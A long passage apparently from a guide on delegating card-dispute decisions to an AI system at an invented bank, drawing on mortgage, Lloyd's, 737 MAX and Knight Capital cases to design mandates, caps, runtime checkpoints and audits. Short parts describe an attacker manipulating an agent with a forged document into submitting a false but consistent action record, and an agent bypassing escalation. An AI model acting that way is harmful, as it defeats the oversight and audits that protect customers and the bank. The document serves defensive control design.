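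The consulting firm Milliman (2026) estimates a 0.168% chance that a lender will ever buy back a loan it sold to Fannie Mae in early 2026. That is about a ninth of the defect rate, although the two figures cover different groups of loans and Milliman's comes from a model. If a $330,000 loan loses a fifth of its value when the lender buys it back and resells it, the expected cost of buybacks is about $110 per loan, which justifies some careful checking but not an unlimited amount.

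Buybacks also seem to be getting rarer. Freddie Mac's *Loan Delivery & Repurchase Trend Reporting* shows that repurchases of performing loans at Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's main competitor, fell by 47% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Lenders may be making fewer mistakes, or Freddie Mac may be demanding buybacks for fewer of them. Rule changes can also lower the count. Milliman points out that a loan with no appraisal can't have an appraisal defect, and lenders now skip the appraisal on about a quarter of new loans.

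Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2026-03)* (2026) removed the requirement that lenders review at least 10% of loans before paying out the money, so the scheme now relies a little more on later checks. Since July 2026, lenders have decided how to sample loans for these reviews, though Fannie Mae can impose a minimum on a lender whose approach is inadequate.

### What went wrong before 2008

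Fannie Mae used much the same scheme before the financial crisis. Lenders gave warranties on the loans they sold to it, its automated underwriting system, Desktop Underwriter, had been in use since the mid-1990s, and it could demand that lenders buy loans back. It still lost so much that the government took control of it in September 2008, and by 2012 it had drawn about $116 billion from the Treasury.

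One fault was that Fannie Mae mostly checked loans for defects after the borrowers had stopped paying, and by then it had bought years of similar loans. In 2012 its regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, announced that the main review would move to shortly after purchase. Fannie Mae's *Single-Family Loan Acquisition & Repurchase Trend Report* (2025) shows that most reviews are of loans whose borrowers are still paying.

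The sanction also failed when Fannie Mae needed it most, because bankrupt lenders couldn't buy back their loans. Fannie Mae recovered more from lenders that survived or were acquired. In 2013 Bank of America, which had taken over the large lender Countrywide, agreed to pay about $3.6 billion in cash and buy back loans for another $6.75 billion. Some of those loans dated from 2000.

Much of the damage came from loans that were within the rules. Fannie Mae had agreed to buy "Alt-A" loans, many of which required little proof of income. They made up about a tenth of its home loans in 2009 and about 40% of that year's credit losses. A reviewer who checked only whether loans met the requirements would have passed many of them. If the invented bank's mandate allowed any courier scan as proof of delivery, an auditor who checked only against the mandate would likewise find nothing wrong with the headphones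 refusal.

Loans made since then have performed better. In June 2025, borrowers were seriously behind on 1.63% of Fannie Mae's remaining loans from 2008 and earlier, compared with 0.59% of those from 2009 to 2019. The share of borrowers with credit scores below 680 was 39% in the older group and 11% in the newer one. This comparison can't show how much the earlier reviews helped, because Fannie Mae tightened its lending rules at the same time. The remaining older loans are also unrepresentative because many of the strongest borrowers have refinanced or moved.

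### Coverholders at Lloyd's

Lloyd's of London is a market where separate insurers, called syndicates, sell cover. A syndicate can authorise an outside firm, called a coverholder, to issue policies on its behalf. A coverholder in Texas might insure local shops against fire without asking anyone in London about each shop. These arrangements bring in more than a third of the market's premiums.

Lloyd's first approves the firm as a coverholder. The insurer then gives it a written contract called a binding authority, which works much like a mandate. The contract names the people who may issue policies and sets the kinds of risk, the territory, the largest sum insured, the total premium the coverholder may take on and how long the contract lasts, usually about a year. It also states how much freedom the coverholder has over prices. Under a stricter form, "prior submit", the insurer approves each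 policy before the coverholder issues it, so insurers can choose sign-off for one firm and delegation for another.

The coverholder sends the insurer regular lists of policies, premiums and claims, often monthly. The insurer compares them with the contract and can send auditors, often from an outside firm, to read a sample of the files. The insurer can demand changes or reduce or end the coverholder's authority, and Lloyd's can withdraw its approval of the coverholder. These are serious threats to a firm that depends on issuing policies. But the insurer usually still has to honour policies already sold, even if the coverholder exceeded its authority.

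The scheme's best-known failure shows how much the first approval matters. In the mid-1970s a Lloyd's syndicate run by Frederick Sasse gave a binding authority to Den-Har Underwriters, an American firm that Lloyd's had not approved. Den-Har insured run-down buildings in places such as the South Bronx in New York, where arson was common. The syndicate's roughly 110 members were personally liable for losses of more than £20 million. Some of them sued, and Lloyd's eventually bore much of the cost. The affair helped bring about the Lloyd's Act 1982, a new law on how the market is governed.

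There is no public error rate for coverholders to compare with the mortgage figures, so the best evidence that the scheme works is that insurers, whose own money is at stake, have kept using it. This is weaker evidence that customers are treated well. In 2015 the Financial Conduct Authority reviewed delegated authority across British general insurance, including business outside Lloyd's, and found that insurers often paid too little attention to the results for customers when they chose and oversaw the firms acting for them. An auditor who checks whether each policy fell within the contract may never look at whether the coverholder handled claims fairly.

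### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that an aircraft design meets safety rules before airlines can fly it. It doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part, so federal law lets it delegate some of this work to the manufacturer. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted for the FAA while on Boeing's payroll. The FAA agreed to the plans for showing compliance, decided which findings to make itself, and supervised the rest through an office of about 45 people.

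The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply, and it relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

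Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. The early version could move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time and worked only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing this change, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

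The official reviews differ on how much delegation was to blame. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, wrote in 2019 that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays properly engaged. It found that on the MAX, the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to judge Boeing's work independently. A special committee appointed by the Transportation Department also defended delegation in 2020. The Democratic majority on the House Transportation Committee was harsher later that year, describing conflicts of interest among the employees who acted for the FAA and a "culture of concealment" at Boeing.

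The FAA had kept the decision about what pilots needed to know about the MAX. In 2016, its staff agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, believing that it activated only in rare, high-speed conditions. Taking back the delegated work would not have helped much if the FAA's engineers had received the same incomplete information.

Independence was a separate problem, because some of the people who represented the FAA were Boeing employees. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". According to the House committee, some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about this test and did not report it to the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Employees in that position have good reasons to keep quiet, and any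 scheme in which a delegate's own staff do the checking will have some of this problem.

The FAA was also understaffed. Its Boeing office had one employee for about every 33 Boeing employees acting on its behalf, and the technical review found that it had too few specialists, some with limited experience. If the FAA had kept more of the work without hiring anyone, each engineer would have had even less time for MCAS. Delegation was at fault in a narrower way, because the FAA let Boeing approve safety work on a system the FAA did not understand, and so the FAA couldn't tell that it should have kept that work.

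The FAA had another chance to act after the Lion Air crash. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had already warned pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The second crash came three months later. Even a fairly quick check does little good if the people who receive the result keep the system running.

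Congress changed the scheme in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA may not delegate findings on certain critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA approves each new employee who will act on its behalf and assigns them FAA advisers, and managers may not interfere with these employees' work. Boeing separately agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

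Even after these reforms, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing's structure still left room for retaliation against employees who acted for the FAA. A month earlier, a door plug had blown off a new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. This was a manufacturing fault, but the National Transportation Safety Board partly blamed FAA audits that had not made Boeing fix repeated problems.

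The FAA has also moved between sign-off and delegation. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery, and inspected every plane itself. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue the certificates again in alternate weeks, with the FAA issuing them in the others. A bank could restore a system's authority in a similar way, by delegating a random half of the cases and comparing the results with the other half.

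### Six conditions for delegation

The three schemes suggest six conditions for delegating a decision and checking it later. The table tests each condition against each scheme.

| Condition | Mortgages | Lloyd's | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can recognise errors afterwards | Mostly, from the file and later data | Breaches of the contract, yes; bad pricing may take years to show | Only with the full design and test results |
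| Harm is reversible or capped | A solvent lender takes the loan back; the borrower may still suffer | Limits on each policy and on total premium | No |
| The checker is independent and informed | The lender's separate reviewers, then Fannie Mae's | The insurer's auditors, partly using the coverholder's data | Boeing paid the first checkers, and the FAA lacked key facts |
| Findings carry consequences | Buybacks, which failed when lenders went bankrupt | Loss of authority | Weak before the crashes |
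| The task stays within what was assessed | Less so before 2008, as riskier loans spread | Not in the Sasse affair | No, once Boeing extended MCAS |
| Checks arrive before losses accumulate | Too late before 2008; now within about 90 days | Regular reports, if the insurer reads them | No; the FAA's warning came after the first crash |

Reversibility affects how a firm has to meet the other conditions. A lender that discovers a falsely stated income three months late can usually still estimate the loss in money. Nobody can do that for a plane crash, so the FAA had to understand MCAS before airlines flew the 737 MAX. Where harm is permanent, the prospect of a later audit can't justify making a decision without a check, although the audit can improve the next decision.

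The conditions can also fail together. Before 2008, Fannie Mae relied on buybacks both to limit its losses and to punish careless lenders. Falling house prices caused the defaults and bankrupted the lenders at the same time, so Fannie Mae lost both protections. A bank that relies on a small software supplier to pay for errors could face the same problem, because a serious fault might bankrupt the supplier.

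Three cases are too few to prove that these conditions are enough, and two of them are well known because they went wrong. The FAA had delegated certification work for decades before the MAX, and US airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. That record doesn't excuse the MCAS failure, but it suggests that delegation can work even where a single mistake could kill hundreds of people, as long as the regulator examines the dangerous parts in advance.

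### When the delegate is an AI system

An AI system makes some of these conditions easier to meet. It can record every document it used and which version of the software ran, whereas an underwriter may not remember why she accepted a payslip last spring. A bank can also test the system on the same 1,000 old disputes before and after a change, running each one several times because some AI systems give different answers to the same input. This test wouldn't work on a claims handler, who would remember the files. Once an auditor finds a fault, the bank can search every past case for it.

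Keeping the task within what the bank assessed is harder. If a coverholder starts insuring a new kind of building, the insurer can see the new policies on its next list. But a supplier can change the model behind a dispute system without any visible sign, and the bank may not find out until the error rate rises. Much the same happened with MCAS, which kept its name after a change that let it do much more. The bank needs a contract that requires notice before a change, and should rerun its tests regularly in case the supplier fails to give it.

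Mortgage lenders already face a mild version of this duty. In April 2026, Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) told them to have policies for the AI they use, manage their suppliers' AI at least as strictly, and disclose what they use if Fannie Mae asks. It did not require them to report each change of model. Fannie Mae updated this letter that October, according to its *Selling Policy Communications*.

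A single software error could also spread across mortgage lending. If Desktop Underwriter misread one kind of income, about 1,200 lenders could approve bad loans for the same reason. The lenders' warranties would do little to protect Fannie Mae if it had waived its claims over that income.

When an error repeats, the timing of checks matters more. The mortgage cycle of about 90 days would be too slow for the invented bank. If the address fault causes 200 wrong refusals a month, the bank would send out about 600 before finishing its first review. In securities trading, as Knight Capital showed, even a same-day check can come too late.

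Consequences are the hardest condition to transfer to software. A lender that has to buy back bad loans will probably train its staff better, and a coverholder can lose its business. Since penalties don't deter software, they have to fall on people who can change it. Under Fannie Mae's warranties, for example, a lender that uses a supplier's AI generally remains bound by its promises about the loan, so it has a reason to test the AI before relying on it.

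Card disputes could meet all six conditions. An auditor can recognise the headphones error from the courier's record, and the bank can refund the $180 if it finds the customer. The bank can also choose auditors who don't work for the disputes department and give them the whole file. It would still have to detect changes its supplier makes and find a repeated fault within days. Until it can do both, it has a good case for delegating only refunds and keeping refusals under sign-off, even if its reviewers catch only half of the errors.

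## Setting the limits of a delegated decision

Each line of a program's mandate should name something the bank can measure, such as an amount, a type of dispute or a field in the courier's record, so that other software can enforce the limits and an auditor can show that the program broke one. An experienced clerk might know what to do if told to use good judgment on small disputes, but that instruction is too vague for software to enforce or an auditor to check.

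The sample below covers the invented bank's credit-card disputes in the United States. It assumes the bank is ready to delegate refusals as well as refunds.

### A sample mandate for the card disputes

| Element | What the mandate states |
|---|---|
| Permitted decisions | The system may refund or refuse a dispute about a parcel that the customer says never arrived. |
| Excluded cases | A person decides disputes that involve suspected fraud or sensitive information, and those in which the customer asks for a person. |
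| Data and tools | The system may read the complaint, the shop's reply, the courier's record and the card transaction. It may credit the card that paid and send an approved letter. |
| Limit per case | $500, counting all disputes by the same customer with the same shop over 90 days. |
| Limits in total | $75,000 of refunds and 400 refusals a day, counting decisions that have not yet taken effect. |
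| Escalation | A person decides any dispute over $500, any refusal to a customer who recently missed a card payment, any case where the courier's address is missing or differs from the customer's, and any case where the system's confidence is below 92%. |
| Owner | The head of card disputes, by name, with a named deputy. |
| Stopping | Software halts the system at either daily limit. The duty manager may halt it at any time without asking. Only the owner and the head of risk, together, may restart it. |
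| Fresh approval | The committee approves any new model, tool, data source or dispute type, and any looser limit or escalation condition. |

The first line lists what the system may do, which is safer than listing what it may not. If customers start disputing cancelled concert tickets, those cases fall outside the mandate even if nobody foresaw them. The list also gives the bank the kind of testable purpose that the OCC suggests.

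The system can refund only the card used for the purchase, so a fraudster who manipulates it can't redirect the money to his own account. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a general rule that when an agent helps a member of staff serve a customer, its authority should cover only actions that the customer has authorised, the staff member is allowed to take and the task requires. An agent handling the headphones dispute could then not access another customer's account, whatever instructions it received.

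The $500 limit comes from the break-even loss of $600 per error. The limit applies to the disputed amount because software can read that from a file, whereas it can't read the cost of an error. If a wrong refusal costs the customer the disputed amount and the bank about $100 in staff time on her complaint, the total reaches $600 when the dispute reaches $500. A wrong refund usually costs less, so $500 is a cautious limit for refunds.

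The amount is a poor guide to harm when a customer is short of money, so the mandate sends refusals to a human reviewer if the customer recently missed a card payment. This test is crude and will overlook some people in difficulty. Separate software can run it, so the agent never has to see the customer's payment history.

A limit on each case fails if someone can split a large case into small ones. A customer who paid $900 for a sofa in two instalments could file two disputes of $450, and the system could refund both without passing the $500 limit. The mandate therefore counts a customer's disputes with the same shop together. *Frontier and agentic AI*, a discussion paper from the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), recommends asking whether a firm controls intended outcomes as well as permitted actions. In the sofa example, each refund is a permitted action, but together they produce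 an outcome the bank meant to prevent.

Escalation also needs a deadline and a default. If a reviewer hasn't answered within two working days, for example, the dispute should stay open and go to the reviewer's manager. If the system's proposal took effect instead, a backlog would quietly turn sign-off into delegation. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* describes another precaution, tying each approval to the exact amount, recipient and account, so that an agent with approval for a $620 refund can't change the payment afterwards.

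### When a confidence score can choose the cases

The 92% threshold works only if the system is calibrated, meaning that it decides about 950 of every 1,000 disputes correctly when it marks them as 95% certain. A language model can attach "95% certain" to any answer, so the bank has to test whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Suppose the bank runs the system on 5,000 old disputes whose correct outcomes it knows.

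| Stated confidence | Disputes | Errors the scores predict | Errors the bank finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4,000 | 40 | 60 |
| 95% | 800 | 40 | 24 |
| 90% | 200 | 20 | 16 |
| All disputes | 5,000 | 100 | 100 |

The system's confidence scores are too high for the disputes it scores highest and too low for the others. These errors cancel out in the average, so a bank that compared only average confidence with average accuracy would conclude that the scores were sound.

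The 92% threshold comes from the cost comparison, in which a $6 review saves more than it costs when the chance of error is above 8%. Only the disputes marked 90% fall below the threshold, about 800 of the 20,000 each month, and reviewing them costs $4,800. If 10% of them were wrong, as their scores imply, the reviews would save $6,000. But only 8% are wrong, so the reviews save $4,800 and the bank breaks even.

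The 60 errors in the top group matter more, and no one reviews them under the threshold. Suppose 50 of them are refusals in which the parcel went to the wrong address, like the one over the headphones. The system assigns these high confidence because it doesn't check the address. Ordinary software can compare the two addresses and send any mismatch to a person. In a full month, that rule would catch about 200 wrong refusals. Even if it also flagged 200 harmless mismatches, such as abbreviated street names, the 400 reviews would cost $2,400 and could prevent up to $30,000 of errors.

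A condition based on a fact in the file can catch far more errors than one based on confidence, but the bank can write it only after someone has discovered the fault it is meant to catch. A confidence threshold has some chance of catching kinds of error nobody has seen. It makes sense to use both, but to expect little from the threshold.

The calibration test also needs many cases. With 400 disputes in the top group instead of 4,000, the bank would be comparing four predicted errors with six actual ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bank should repeat the test for each new version of the model and when something outside the model changes, such as the format of a courier's records.

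### A cap on the total

Every limit so far applies to a single case or customer, so none of them stops an error that the system repeats quickly across many cases. If an update made the system reopen old disputes and refund ten a second at an average of $120, each refund would be within the $500 limit, but together they would come to about $4.3 million in an hour. The daily cap of $75,000 would stop the system after about a minute.

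The cap should be higher than the refunds on the busiest ordinary day and well below a loss that would hurt the bank. If the invented bank decides about 670 disputes a day and refunds 400 of them, it pays out around $48,000, so a $75,000 cap leaves room for variation. Valid claims could still reach the cap if, for example, a large retailer goes bankrupt and thousands of customers dispute undelivered orders in the same week. The bank would then have to decide whether to raise the cap. Someone should read a sample of that day's refunds first, because valid claims and a fault can produce the same total.

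Refusals need a separate limit on their number, because a refusal pays nothing out and so doesn't count toward a limit on money. Neither limit helps when errors build up slowly. The address problem causes about seven wrong refusals a day, which would never bring the total to 400, so the bank has to find that sort of error through its audit.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million because of software that ran for 45 minutes without an enforceable limit on its total exposure. The fullest official account is the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

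The fault began years earlier. Knight's order router, SMARS, took each customer order (a "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to the market until it had filled the parent. An old feature called Power Peg did this too, and used a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

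In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second check.

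At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled because its counter no longer worked. SMARS sent millions of orders in response to 212 small customer orders, and bought or sold more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning.

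An internal account that collected these unmatched trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. At the morning's average pace of nearly $150 million a minute, a connected limit would have taken effect within seconds. Senior staff noticed the account growing soon after the opening, but their monitoring screen relied on people to watch it, didn't display the limits, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy.

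Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The technology team searched for the cause while SMARS kept trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. That activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the losses grow faster. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty for breaking the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013).

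Having a person approve the orders in advance would not have been a practical substitute for any of the missing controls. A reviewer would have approved the 212 customer orders because they were genuine, and the fault arose only afterwards. Reviewing the child orders that the router generated from them would have meant checking nearly 1,500 trades a second, each for about 100 shares and none strange on its own. Mandatory approval would have prevented the loss only by stopping the router, which would also have stopped the firm's normal business.

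Human approval would have helped earlier. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the new code could have revealed the missed server and averted the event. Such a check is sign-off on a system change. These changes happen a few times a month, and the second technician has a specific question to answer. The exposure limit had to be automatic because it had to work within seconds. Stopping the system required both a technical switch and a person who already knew she was allowed to use it.

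In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule requires, but certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed similar wording beforehand, and the chief executive didn't notice the error. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

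Several details of the invented bank's mandate come from this case. The caps include decisions that haven't yet taken effect, because Knight's position limits excluded orders still in the market. The duty manager can halt the system before anyone understands the fault. Restarting it takes two people, because an attempted repair can do more damage than the original error.

### Checking each action before it happens

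A mandate that existed only on paper would have helped Knight as little as its $2 million limit did. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a written scope and the software that enforces it as two halves of one mechanism. Only the software stops the agent at its limits, and outsiders need the written scope to inspect them.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a design for enforcing the limits on delegated decisions, on 3 July 2026. It wrote the paper with eight industry members, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa. SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. An action goes ahead only after the agent has declared it and the checkpoint has authorised and assessed it. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory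 expectation, so banks in Singapore do not have to follow it.

The agent first submits a governance envelope, SAFR's term for a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence (Rajah & Tann Asia, *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*). The checkpoint then works through four components.

1. **Agent identity.** The checkpoint matches the agent to an entry in the firm's register before it considers anything else.
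2. **Controls repository.** It retrieves the rules that apply to the action. They can come from regulation, the firm's policies, the product's terms or a mandate that a customer has given.
3. **Disposition engine.** It compares the action with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
4. **Audit log.** It records the decision in a file to which the firm can add entries but whose existing entries nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

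"Observe" lets the action proceed but flags it for monitoring, according to Fintech News Singapore (2026). At the invented bank, this would suit a refund that is within every limit but unusual, such as the tenth from the same small shop in a morning.

Five factors determine how strict the outcome should be: whether the firm can reverse the action, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, quotes these from the MAS paper and adds that a firm can't recognise an unusual action until it has a record of normal ones. Boksic writes for a company that sells software for keeping such records, but the point holds regardless.

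A runtime check is good at establishing whether an agent is allowed to take an action, but much weaker at establishing whether it should. Under SAFR, for example, a $620 dispute would go to a person, but the wrongful refusal over the headphones might well go through because it breaks no limit. SAFR allows for controls on the quality of evidence, but to catch this error the bank would have to know to write one that compares the addresses.

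SAFR is most useful for escalation. The MAS paper criticises current escalation, which is often "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no record of the response. Knight's 97 emails fit that description. Under SAFR, the reviewer would get the envelope with its evidence, and the log would record the mandate that applied, the rules used, the outcome and the reasons for it, and how long each stage took.

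The MAS paper acknowledges a weakness in the envelope. Because the agent writes the envelope, an attacker who manipulates the agent with a forged document could make it submit a false but consistent account. A bank can reduce this risk by collecting some of the record from sources other than the agent. For example, if an agent reports that it opened the delivery record, the server that holds the delivery record can confirm this.

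Firms can build SAFR in two ways. One is native integration, where the agent itself produces the envelope before each action. The other is a gateway that intercepts the requests an existing agent sends to other systems. A gateway seems safer for an agent from an outside supplier, as long as the agent has no other route to the payment system.

### Four stages of entry

A bank shouldn't give a new system the whole sample mandate on its first day. It can extend the system's authority in four stages and decide before each one what evidence would justify the next.

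| Stage | What the system does | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No effect | Decides every dispute in a file that no customer sees, while staff decide the real ones | Error rate within the level the board accepts, overall and for each type of dispute; a calibration test |
| 2. Sign-off | Proposes decisions that reviewers approve or change | A measured catch rate; a reason for each override and a fix for repeated faults; a trial of the draft mandate |
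| 3. Small, reversible cases | Refunds up to $100 alone; reviewers decide the rest | Audited error rate; no breaches of the mandate; successful tests of the cap, the stop and a look-back |
| 4. Wider delegation | Decides refunds, then refusals, up to $500 | The same evidence again for each type of decision added |

In the first stage, an auditor needs to decide a sample of disputes independently, including some on which staff and the system agree. Their agreement doesn't prove the system is accurate, because staff also make mistakes and may overlook the same address as the system. If the auditor finds 40 errors in 2,000 disputes, the true error rate is probably between 1.4% and 2.7%. At $20 a file, the audit costs $40,000, less than two weeks of full sign-off.

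The second stage lets the bank test the mandate before relying on it. Reviewers still approve every decision, but software marks the disputes that the draft mandate would have left to the system. The auditor then checks those disputes for errors. If most of the serious errors are among them, the escalation conditions are selecting the wrong cases, and the bank has learned this while reviewers can still catch the errors. A low override rate alone does not justify moving to the next stage.

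Managers will want to leave this stage early because, on the earlier figures, full sign-off costs the bank about $78,000 a month more than delegation with 600 audits. That extra cost is a fair reason to collect the evidence quickly, but if the project plan fixes the date of stage three in advance, staff will tend to produce evidence that supports moving on by that date.

The third stage starts with refunds because a wrong one mostly costs the bank its own money. Some refunds are easier to reverse than others. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* warns that a firm can't undo an executed payment, and a transfer to a stranger's account may be gone within minutes. A credit on the customer's own card is easier to correct, though taking it back will annoy her. The bank should also test its controls during this stage. It can lower the cap for an afternoon to see whether the system stops, and ask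 staff to list every customer that an imagined fault would have affected.

The bank delegates refusals last because the customers they harm often don't complain, so a month with few complaints is very weak evidence that the refusals were right. Each new type of dispute should start at the first stage. The bank can infer almost nothing about cancelled subscriptions from a good record on missing parcels, because the evidence is a contract instead of a courier's scan. Rules for moving back a stage after bad results should be part of the audit that produces those results.

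### How authority widens without approval

Even a careful mandate can loosen without anyone deciding to loosen it. In December the dispute desk has a backlog, so a manager raises the limit from $500 to $750 for two weeks, and in March it is still $750. The supplier adds a feature that lets the agent offer vouchers. Someone changes the software that sorts incoming disputes, and some subscription cases start arriving labelled as missing parcels. Each change is small and probably had a good reason.

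A cap that adjusts itself can also cause this. If the bank set the daily cap at one and a half times last month's average refunds, and fraud pushed refunds up by 10% a month, the cap would rise with them and never stop anything. After a year, the cap would be about three times as high. A fixed sum that the committee reviews twice a year is less convenient but doesn't have this problem.

Change control prevents these drifts by sorting changes in advance.

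| Change | What it needs |
|---|---|
| New model version, tool, data source or dispute type | Full test and fresh approval by the committee |
| Higher limit or cap, or a looser escalation condition | Fresh approval; a temporary increase ends on a set date |
| Small change to instructions or letters | A repeat of the standard test on old disputes; approval only if results shift |
| Lower limit, stricter condition or suspension | No prior approval; the duty manager records it |

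The table makes it much easier to tighten the mandate than to loosen it. A manager who fears a fault at midnight shouldn't have to convene a committee before tightening it, but someone who wants to loosen it to clear a backlog can wait a day. The temporary increase in December would have ended automatically in the new year unless the owner had asked for more time and explained why.

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) recommends that firms renew authorisation whenever the underlying model is updated, the agent's workflow changes, or an outside service changes how the agent's actions take effect. The principle is right, but a bank that followed it literally might need approvals every few days. As a compromise, the third line of the table allows routine edits without new approval if they pass a test, though an edit could still cause mistakes in a type of dispute that the test doesn't include.

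The bank should store the limits where neither the agent nor the disputes department can change them alone, and log every change. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between AI agents, notes that an auditor may need to know whether someone changed a payment policy before a transaction, or whether the agent bypassed an escalation. Without a log of changes, a $700 refund under a $750 limit looks proper, and the auditor has no reason to ask who set the limit.

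Rules about changes work only for changes the bank knows about. Each morning, software can compare the model version, instructions, tools and limits in use on every server with those the committee approved, and suspend the system if they differ. A similar comparison at Knight would have found the eighth server before the market opened. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers may not reveal enough for this comparison. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* leaves a firm in that position to choose between running the model itself and delegating less. The invented bank could delegate less by keeping refusals under sign-off.

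## Designing the audit of delegated decisions

The wrongful refusal over the headphones broke no limit in the invented bank's mandate, so the bank has to rely on its decision audit to find such errors. Before the audit starts, the bank should decide what to log, what counts as an error, which files to read, who reads them, and how to respond to each result. If it waits until after a bad month to decide on a response, the managers embarrassed by the results will choose it.

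### What to log

An auditor who selects the headphones dispute for review in March needs the evidence the system had in January. The bank should store copies of the complaint, the shop's reply and the courier's record, because by March a link may be broken or lead to a corrected page. It should also store the model version, the mandate in force that day, the instructions given to the system, the result of every tool the system used, the decision and the letter to the customer. Running the system again can't replace these records because it may give a different answer.

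The log also needs to record later events, such as complaints and reversals, and each file's chance of being sampled for audit, which the bank uses to calculate its error rate. In *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, Matthew Arthurs advises insurers to document the audit itself by recording what they sampled and why, what they found, and what they changed as a result.

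The bank can test the log by picking ten decisions at random each month and asking someone outside the disputes department to reconstruct them from the log alone. If that person can't, the bank should fix the log before needing it for a look-back.

Legal minimums for keeping records may be too short for the audit. Regulation Z generally requires firms to keep evidence of compliance for two years, and the EU's AI Act will require firms that use high-risk systems to keep their logs for at least six months. A fault can go unnoticed for longer, so the bank should keep its logs for as long as customers can bring a claim, to the extent privacy law allows.

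### What counts as an error

Two auditors without a written definition will count different things. The bank could use these categories:

| Finding | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcome | The system refuses a refund that the bank owed | Counts toward the error rate |
| Severe error | A wrong refusal leaves a customer unable to pay her rent | Counts toward the error rate and triggers action by itself |
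| Breach of the mandate | The system correctly refuses a $620 dispute | The bank counts it separately and explains every case |
| Right outcome, wrong reason | The system refuses a false claim only because it treats any courier scan as proof | The bank looks for the same fault in other files |
| Faulty handling | The refusal is right, but the letter gives the wrong reason | The bank counts it separately and corrects the letter |

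Hindsight causes the hardest disagreements. Suppose the courier's record looked perfect, the system refused a refund, and the customer later sent a photograph of her parcel on a stranger's doorstep. The refusal was reasonable on the file but wrong on the facts, and the bank owes her a refund in any case. Auditors should record both judgments. The system's reasoning is faulty if many decisions are wrong on the file, but if they are right on the file and wrong on the facts, it collects too little evidence and a better model won't help much.

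### Random, stratified and targeted samples

In a simple random sample, every dispute has the same chance of selection, so the share of errors in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share among all disputes. In a stratified sample, the bank divides the disputes into groups and draws a random sample from each. It can then read more files from the groups where errors do more harm, but it has to weight the results to estimate the overall share of errors.

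Suppose the system makes 8,000 refusals and 12,000 refunds a month. The bank reads 400 refusals and finds 14 errors (3.5%), then reads 200 refunds and finds two (1%). Dividing the 16 errors by the 600 files gives 2.7%, which is too high because refusals make up a larger share of the sample than of all disputes. Weighting each error rate by the share of disputes that end in that decision gives 40% of 3.5% plus 60% of 1%, or 2%.

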